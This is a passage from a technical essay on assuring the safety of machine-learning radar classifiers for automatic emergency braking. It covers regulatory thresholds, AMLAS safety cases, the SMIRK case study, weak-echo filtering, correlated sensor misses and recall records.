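| Changes after retraining | Software identification and extension of approval in UN R171 | ISO/PAS 8800, clause 14 | None |

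The component standards cover every row, but they are voluntary and let the manufacturer choose the method and the pass mark. The vehicle tests are binding and have clear pass marks, but they cover only some of the conditions. A supplier that sells the same classifier to two carmakers may therefore have to meet two different sets of thresholds, neither published.

### Explanation or traceable evidence?

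Markus Borg argued that external assessors need to understand why a system is safe. These standards and regulations mostly address this need through records. ISO 26262 requires safety requirements to be traced to tests, as Borg described. UN R171 requires a documentation package that gives the authority access to the system's basic design. ISO/PAS 8800 and R185 rely on an argument that an assessor can examine.

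A manufacturer could meet such requirements with a network that nobody can interpret, as long as it can trace the training data, software version, test results and reasons for accepting the risk. The draft of ISO/PAS 8800 includes saliency maps and interpretable internal features only as optional measures. The AI Act's transparency obligation comes closest to requiring explanation, but it concerns whether people can use a system's output properly, not whether they know which radar echoes produced it.

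This approach is reasonable because there is only weak evidence that heat maps help people predict when a radar network will fail. After a crash, however, traceable records can show which classifier version the car used and how it performed in tests, but not why it missed a pedestrian. To find out why, an investigator needs the recorded radar data, which FMVSS 127 does not require the car to store.

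### Should the law set fixed thresholds?

A fixed threshold gives every manufacturer the same minimum and lets a regulator check it without relying on the manufacturer's judgement. A company that chooses both the target and the measure could pick an average over all distances, which hides misses close to the car. In the FMVSS 127 rulemaking, one alternative to the false-braking tests was for manufacturers to document that they had followed process standards (listed in the contents of the final rule on govinfo). The adopted text kept the track tests and does not require that documentation. An inspector can measure whether a car exceeds 0.25 g in one test run, but judging the quality of a development process takes much longer.

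Fixed thresholds also expose shortcomings. According to NHTSA, preliminary tests of model year 2025 cars showed that current systems have trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Without specified speeds and lighting conditions, manufacturers could more easily call these systems adequate.

The main objection to a threshold for the network itself is that the right value depends on the rest of the car. Suppose a carmaker adopts the EU's indicative 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour for a driverless car and allots a tenth of it, *A* = 10⁻⁸, to missed pedestrians. If the car has to brake for a pedestrian *r* times per hour, and a failure to brake is fatal with probability *h*, the permitted probability of a miss is

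*p* = *A*/(*rh*).

With one such event every ten hours and one death in ten failures, *p* is one in a million. In a busy city with one event per hour, *p* falls to one in ten million. If a camera independently catches 99 percent of the radar's misses, the radar can be allowed to miss 100 times as many. A single legal limit for all radar classifiers would therefore be too lax for some cars and needlessly strict for others. Verifying limits this low would also take far more test events than any manufacturer could stage on a track.

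Developers can also train a network for fixed tests. A team can record the steel plate and the mannequin hundreds of times until the network recognises both, but this shows little about how it handles manhole covers or people pushing bicycles. A threshold can also exceed what the technology reliably achieves. NHTSA justified its proposed two-year delay by saying that the technology had progressed less than expected. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary. NHTSA had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year, so if that estimate is right, the delay would lead to many preventable deaths.

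These arguments support different rules for the car and for the network. Fixed thresholds work well for a complete car in a defined test, because the result does not depend on how the manufacturer divides the task between radar and camera. For the network, it makes more sense to require the manufacturer to set its own thresholds and justify them to an assessor before testing begins, so that it cannot choose them to fit the results. For the pedestrian classifier, the manufacturer might commit to a maximum miss rate at 30 m with a wet radar cover, a condition that FMVSS 127 excludes from its tests.

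## What would a safety case for a radar network need?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Several of the standards and rules described above call for one but leave the argument to the manufacturer. The example here is a radar network that recognises pedestrians for emergency braking in a car driving at up to 60 km/h in rain, where the driver remains responsible.

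The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) builds a safety argument in six stages, in a fixed order: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*). Each stage produces one part of the argument, which is drawn as a tree. The top claim rests on smaller claims, and each branch ends in evidence, such as a test report. Notes beside the branches record context and assumptions. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) adds more detail on monitoring after release.

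### From stopping distance to miss rate

AMLAS starts with the whole car, because a network's error causes harm only through the car's actions. At 60 km/h, a car travels 16.7 m per second. If it brakes at 6 m/s² on a wet road and needs half a second to confirm a pedestrian and build up brake pressure, it stops in about 32 m, so it needs to recognise a pedestrian in its path from at least that far away.

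Hawkins and colleagues want this first requirement to be independent of any particular technology. Developers then translate it into measurable properties of the network, which must always cover both performance and robustness. For the example, the requirements could be:

- At 32 m, the classifier misses at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000.
- It causes at most one unwanted emergency braking in 10 million hours.
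- Both limits hold in rain of up to 20 mm per hour, with up to 0.1 mm of water on the radar cover, and at all temperatures the carmaker permits.

The top claim is that the classifier meets these requirements in the stated conditions. The two limits are illustrative, and a real team would derive them from accident data and from what else in the car can catch an error.

In the earlier rain example, heavy rain and a wet cover cut the detection range for a pedestrian from 100 m to 63 m, which is still almost twice the distance needed here. The actual margin is smaller because that calculation left out echoes from the rain itself.

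AMLAS treats the car-level requirements as an assumption, which the carmaker has to justify in a separate safety case for the whole car. For example, if worn tyres limit deceleration to 4.5 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 39 m, and even perfect evidence for recognition at 32 m would no longer be enough.

### What evidence exists today

The table rates the public evidence for the example. Carmakers may have results that they have not published.

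| Part of the argument | Evidence needed | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Hazard analysis and braking calculation | Available | Uses known physics and vehicle data |
| Requirements | Ranges of rain, cover water, temperature and interference | Partly available | Many signal losses are known, but not the effects of years of ageing |
| Data | Pedestrians at all distances in measured rain | Missing | K-Radar's weather results cover only sedans, and it gives no rain rates |
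| Data | Recordings from many new and old units of one radar | Missing | Public datasets use one or a few units |
| Training | Record of design choices and internal tests | Available | Normal development records are enough |
| Verification | 3,000 pedestrian encounters in rain without a miss | Missing | Public rain recordings are far too small |
| Verification | Amount of rain at which the network fails | Partly available | Simulation is possible but needs validation |
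| Verification | Performance under interference | Partly available | Most tests use simulated interference |
| Integration | Repeat tests on the car's processor, then track tests | Available | The procedures exist |
| Integration | How often radar and camera miss the same pedestrian | Partly available | Cars with both sensors can record this, but it takes many encounters |
| Operation | Detection of a wet or dirty cover, with limits on use | Partly available | Methods exist, but their error rates on the road are uncertain |
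| Operation | Records of near misses and software versions | Partly available | Recording is feasible, but the rules described above mainly cover crashes |

The claims about data are the weakest in the safety case. Hawkins and colleagues require data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For this classifier, relevant data would come from the same radar model, mounted behind a wet bumper of the same kind. Complete data would cover every combination of rain rate and distance that matters. Accurate labels need a reference that rain does not impair, such as a satellite positioning receiver worn by the test pedestrian. Balanced data would include enough children and enough people in unusual clothing.

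The developers may use one part of the data for training and another for their own tests. A third part, the verification data, must stay hidden from them, and people sufficiently independent of the development must do the final testing. By the 3/*n* rule, showing a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss. Testing this in rain would take 250 hours if the team can stage one encounter every five minutes.

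Unwanted braking is much harder to test. The limit of one in 10 million hours requires the 30 million failure-free hours calculated earlier. A carmaker could collect these in customers' cars by running the classifier without access to the brakes and recording when it would have braked. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, this would take 300 days. But if it rains during a twentieth of the driving, the same fleet would need more than 16 years to collect 30 million hours in rain. The team would have to use a weaker limit for rain alone, or base its argument on tests of selected difficult scenes.

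Formal proofs about small input changes cannot replace these tests, for the reasons given earlier. Paterson and colleagues describe a more useful test for a camera that reads road signs. They add fog in small steps until the network no longer meets its requirement, then compare that fog level with the level expected in use. A radar team could raise the simulated rain rate in the same way. If the network failed at 15 mm per hour, the team would have to improve it or lower the limit of 20 mm per hour in the top claim.

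### What SMIRK demonstrated

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022), a Swedish study, presents a complete safety case for SMIRK, a simulated emergency braking system. The study applied AMLAS and made the safety case, code and data public. The case contains 34 documents and other items. Although Markus Borg had called for explainability first, the networks in SMIRK do not explain their outputs, and the safety argument relies on requirements, tests and records instead.

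SMIRK's radar uses conventional processing, and its neural networks analyze only camera images. When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, the YOLOv5 network searches the latest image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network uses the reconstruction method described earlier to check whether the object resembles the training data, and SMIRK rejects the detection if it does not. This check is meant to prevent braking for ghosts, which in SMIRK are objects that YOLOv5 mistakes for pedestrians. A final set of rules checks whether the object is physically plausible before the car brakes at full force.

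The team identified the same two hazards as in the radar example, a missed pedestrian and unwanted braking. It rated the missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake but can do almost nothing about unwanted braking.

The simulator supplied eight human figures, each in 616 scenarios. Three adult figures appeared in the training data and two others in the developers' tests. The remaining three, a woman, a child and a male road worker, appeared only in the verification data. A separate company ran the verification, and the table gives the results.

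| Requirement | Limit applied | Camera network alone | With the anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The anomaly check reduced false detections from 330 to 23, which brought the system within that limit. But it also rejected real people, so the number of images with a missed person within 50 m rose from 165 to 2,927. Most of the extra misses involved the road worker, whose misses rose from 54 to 2,600. If he appeared in a third of the images within 50 m, as he did in the whole set, the system missed him in about 8 percent of the images he appeared in. The average miss rate of 3.2 percent met the limit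 for misses, but the rate for the road worker probably did not.

The limit tested in the last row also differs from the written requirement, which allows two or more misses in only 1 percent of the sequences. The test allowed 3 percent, so the result of 2.3 percent passes the test but fails the requirement.

Borg and colleagues then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, chosen to cover every pair of conditions. The requirement was to start braking, which SMIRK did in all 25, including two in which the car hit the pedestrian. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 m away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which hardly slowed before the impact. In the other, braking reduced the car's speed from 11 to 3.1 m/s.

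SMIRK never braked in 13 scenarios with simple shapes such as cones and cubes, or when the team repeated them with small random changes. Even if all 26 runs were independent, they would show with 95 percent confidence only that the rate of unwanted braking is below about 11 percent.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge that these results apply to very simple conditions. The simulations assume clear daylight, clean sensors, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. The only false targets are those the team added. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature, and the researchers note that more detailed signatures might have changed the results. They also warn against using SMIRK in a real car. SMIRK shows how to assemble a safety case, but it provides no evidence about radar networks or rain.

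### Keeping weak echoes in the car's path

Researchers at Porsche and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology have looked for ways, mainly for driverless functions, to stop filters from discarding a pedestrian's weak echoes before classification. In their 2024 review, Brühl, Ewecker and colleagues found little research on how radar could provide error guarantees, and no radar dataset devoted to safety-critical scenes. They proposed judging each radar point by the harm that ignoring it could cause, since a weak echo in the car's path matters more than one behind the car.

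Brühl, Glönkler and colleagues (2025), in *SAFERad*, turned this idea into a filter for automated parking at up to 30 km/h. It uses no neural network. For each point, the program multiplies three scores between 0 and 1. They depend on whether the point lies in or near the planned path, how little room the car has to stop, and how fast the car would hit an object there. The speed score is

*s* = *v*²/*v*²ₘₐₓ,

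where *v* is the collision speed and *v*ₘₐₓ is 30 km/h. If the product of the three scores is at least 0.1, the program stops removing weak points from a small region around that point for the next five radar cycles. A pedestrian whose echo is barely visible in one cycle then has a better chance of forming an object in the following ones.

The team tested the filter on the RadarScenes recordings, which contain 4.45 hours of driving and a class label for every moving object's points. The recordings include hardly any dangerous scenes, so the team created some by bending the car's planned path towards pedestrians and cyclists. These scenes contained 187,106 critical points. The table shows how many of these the clustering step grouped into objects. Echo strengths are relative to a reflector of one square metre.

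| Ordinary filter removes echoes below | Critical points in a cluster, ordinary filter | Critical points in a cluster, new filter | Increase in all clustered points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 0.04% | 76.3% | 24-fold |
| −5 dB | 0.4% | 76.3% | 7-fold |
| −10 dB | 7.0% | 76.6% | 3-fold |
| −15 dB | 32.3% | 77.5% | 1.8-fold |

The gain is large because pedestrians can reflect very weakly. Brühl and colleagues cite measurements as low as −17 dB, below the cutoff of even the mildest filter in the table. But the extra clusters may include many ghosts. RadarScenes does not distinguish noise from stationary objects, so the team could not measure how often the new filter would cause unwanted braking. In the artificial scenes, fewer than 4 percent of the points that the filter rated critical belonged to the pedestrians and cyclists.

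The paper's own results contradict its further claim that the method can guarantee that information about critical objects is not lost. The scoring failed to recognise 5 percent of the critical points, and with the −10 dB setting the filter still removed 16 percent. Because the scores are multiplied, the total can never exceed the speed score, so a point that the car would hit at less than 9.5 km/h never counts as critical. Raising *v*ₘₐₓ to 60 km/h for the example classifier while keeping the same threshold would raise this limit to 19 km/h.

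In the safety case, such a filter could support a claim that the classifier receives the weak echoes it needs. The team would have to show this for whole pedestrians, because losing a few points may not matter if enough others remain. The team would also need to count false alarms in real rain, where strong raindrop echoes in the car's path might repeatedly switch the filter off.

### When two sensors miss the same pedestrian

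Hawkins and colleagues allow a second sensor to relax the requirements on the classifier if that sensor does not itself rely on machine learning, but a modern camera system usually does. A second sensor reduces missed detections only if the car is allowed to brake when just one sensor detects an object. In SMIRK, the camera network examines an object only after the radar has detected it, so the camera can prevent unwanted braking but cannot detect a pedestrian the radar missed.

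Suppose the car brakes when either sensor reports a pedestrian, and each sensor misses 1 in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian once in a million. But heavy wet snow can cover both sensors, and a shared clock fault can disturb both. If a share β of each sensor's misses comes from such common causes, the joint miss rate is

*P* = β*p* + (1 − β)²*p*²,

where *p* is the miss rate of each sensor. With *p* = 0.001 and β = 1 percent, the common causes contribute 10 misses per million and independent coincidences about one. The joint rate is therefore 11 in a million, about eleven times higher than under independence. With β at 10 percent, it is about a hundred times higher. A third sensor with the same weakness would hardly help, because it would not remove the 10 misses per million.

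Sensors can also fail together without any shared fault. Suppose each of two sensors misses 1 pedestrian in 2,000 in ordinary conditions, but 1 in 20 during the worst 1 percent of encounters, such as a dark figure in heavy rain. Each then misses about 1 in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses are independent within each condition, both sensors miss the same pedestrian about 25 times in a million, nearly always in the bad conditions. Each sensor's average miss rate is therefore not enough to work out how often both will miss.

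To measure the dependence, a test team can record both sensors alongside an independent reference and count how many of the radar's misses the camera also misses. If the camera detects all 300 pedestrians in a sample that the radar missed, the team can claim with 95 percent confidence that the camera misses fewer than 1 in 100 of the pedestrians the radar misses. If the radar misses one pedestrian per 1,000, collecting that sample takes about 300,000 encounters. Demonstrating full independence would take about three million.

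The team can learn more from fewer encounters by choosing cases in which the radar is likely to fail, such as a wet cover or a pedestrian beside a truck. It should report results separately for rain, darkness and distance. Artificial faults also help, but they reveal only the shared causes of failure that somebody thought to test. The reference must also work when both sensors fail. Otherwise, people missed by every sensor would go uncounted, as with K-Radar's labels, and the measured dependence would be too low.

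### Updates and limits on use

A safety case applies to one version of the network in one configuration. Paterson and colleagues therefore also apply the deployment checks to every later update. The amount of new evidence needed depends on what changed.

| Change | Parts of the case to repeat |
|---|---|
| New version of a software library | Tests on the car's processor |
| Weights stored with fewer bits | Verification tests on the car's processor |
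| Retraining with new recordings | Data checks, verification and integration |
| New chirp settings or another radar model | Requirements for the input, data, verification and integration |
| Use in snow as well as rain | All parts, starting with the hazard analysis |

After each retraining, a carmaker can replay stored radar data through the new network instead of spending another 250 hours driving in the rain, provided the recordings contain the signal from before the first processing step that changed. But if developers use the failures from a test to improve the network, those recordings become training material, and the next test needs new ones. Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. A network whose miss rate is just at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing a test designed to give 95 percent confidence. If a team tests 20 such networks, each on new data, the chance that at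 least one passes is 64 percent. The safety case should therefore list every version tested, including those that failed.

The case also has to define what the car does when conditions exceed those in the top claim. If a monitor estimates that water on the cover has cut reliable recognition to 20 m, the car can stop in time only from 46 km/h or less, with the braking figures used above. Cruise control can keep the car below this speed. Emergency braking can't slow a car that the driver is controlling whenever the radar becomes less reliable, so the system has to warn the driver. Emergency braking can stay active, because late braking still reduces the impact speed. If the rain is causing ghost objects, the car could temporarily require the camera to confirm what the radar detects, but it would then miss more objects in the dark. The case needs separate evidence for each of these modes and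 for the monitor that selects between them.

Paterson and colleagues distinguish this monitoring in the car from a slower review of whether the original requirements still make sense. In their medical example, a system for diagnosing prostate cancer gave a correct diagnosis but marked too little of the affected tissue. The developers had not considered this hazard and had to revise their analysis. For radar, a new type of reflective clothing or a sharp rise in the number of interfering radars could require a similar revision.

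### Incident and recall records

The car can save a record whenever the driver brakes hard and the classifier has reported nothing, to capture misses that do not end in a crash. It should also save one every time it brakes automatically, since unwanted braking often ends without a crash. Each record needs the radar data, the software version, the monitor's output and the driver's actions.

Recalls show that conventional radar systems make similar errors. In 2015, Honda recalled Acura MDX and RLX cars in the United States because their automatic braking could mistake metal fences and guard rails for obstacles. That year, Ford also recalled F-150 pickups because their cruise-control radar could mistake a large, reflective truck in the next lane for one in the pickup's own lane, causing the pickup to brake. Neither company's description of the defect mentioned a neural network. These recalls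 support testing beside guard rails and trucks, but they don't show whether a learned classifier would do better.

In October 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars after a software update caused false collision warnings and unwanted braking. Tesla traced the problem to a communication fault between two chips, which made the cars' neural networks run inconsistently. These networks processed camera images, not radar data. AMLAS requires tests of the integrated system because tests of the network alone can miss faults like this one.

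Recall records are a poor basis for estimating failure rates. They describe defects that a manufacturer or regulator has recognised, but usually leave out how many hours the vehicles were driven or how many pedestrians they encountered. A short public description may also fail to mention that the defective system included a learned component. To compare radar networks with conventional processing, regulators would need manufacturers to report the type of processing along with exposure, such as hours driven or pedestrians encountered.

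### Can a safety case become paperwork?

Critics of safety cases argue that a team can write one to justify a decision it has already made. The standard example is a British Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was already safe. The work had become a paperwork exercise, and they missed the fire hazard.

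Machine learning makes this easier to repeat, because a team can choose a favourable dataset, measure or threshold. Parts of the SMIRK case illustrate the risk. It requires the system to find 93 percent of pedestrians, a number taken from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked that the number worked for SMIRK but did not derive it from an acceptable risk of injury. They also report that industrial partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, so the project largely removed the record of who contributed what. In a real car, that would make it harder to hold anyone responsible for a weak argument.

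Without a safety case, an assessor usually gets a set of separate test reports with no stated connection to the danger. A safety case gives the assessor specific claims to challenge. SMIRK's published requirements and detailed results let a reader find two problems that a single accuracy figure would have hidden: the mismatch between the 1 and 3 percent limits, and the high miss rate for the road worker.

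This reply works only if somebody looks for such errors and can stop the release, and following AMLAS does not ensure that. Paterson and colleagues say their evidence shows that people can apply the method in several fields. They leave open how to set precise safety limits for a network or justify its data. No study they cite measures whether products with an AMLAS case cause fewer accidents.

A carmaker can make the safety case harder to manipulate by setting the failure conditions in advance. For the example classifier, it could register the 3,000 rain encounters with an outside assessor before the first run and agree that a single miss blocks the release.
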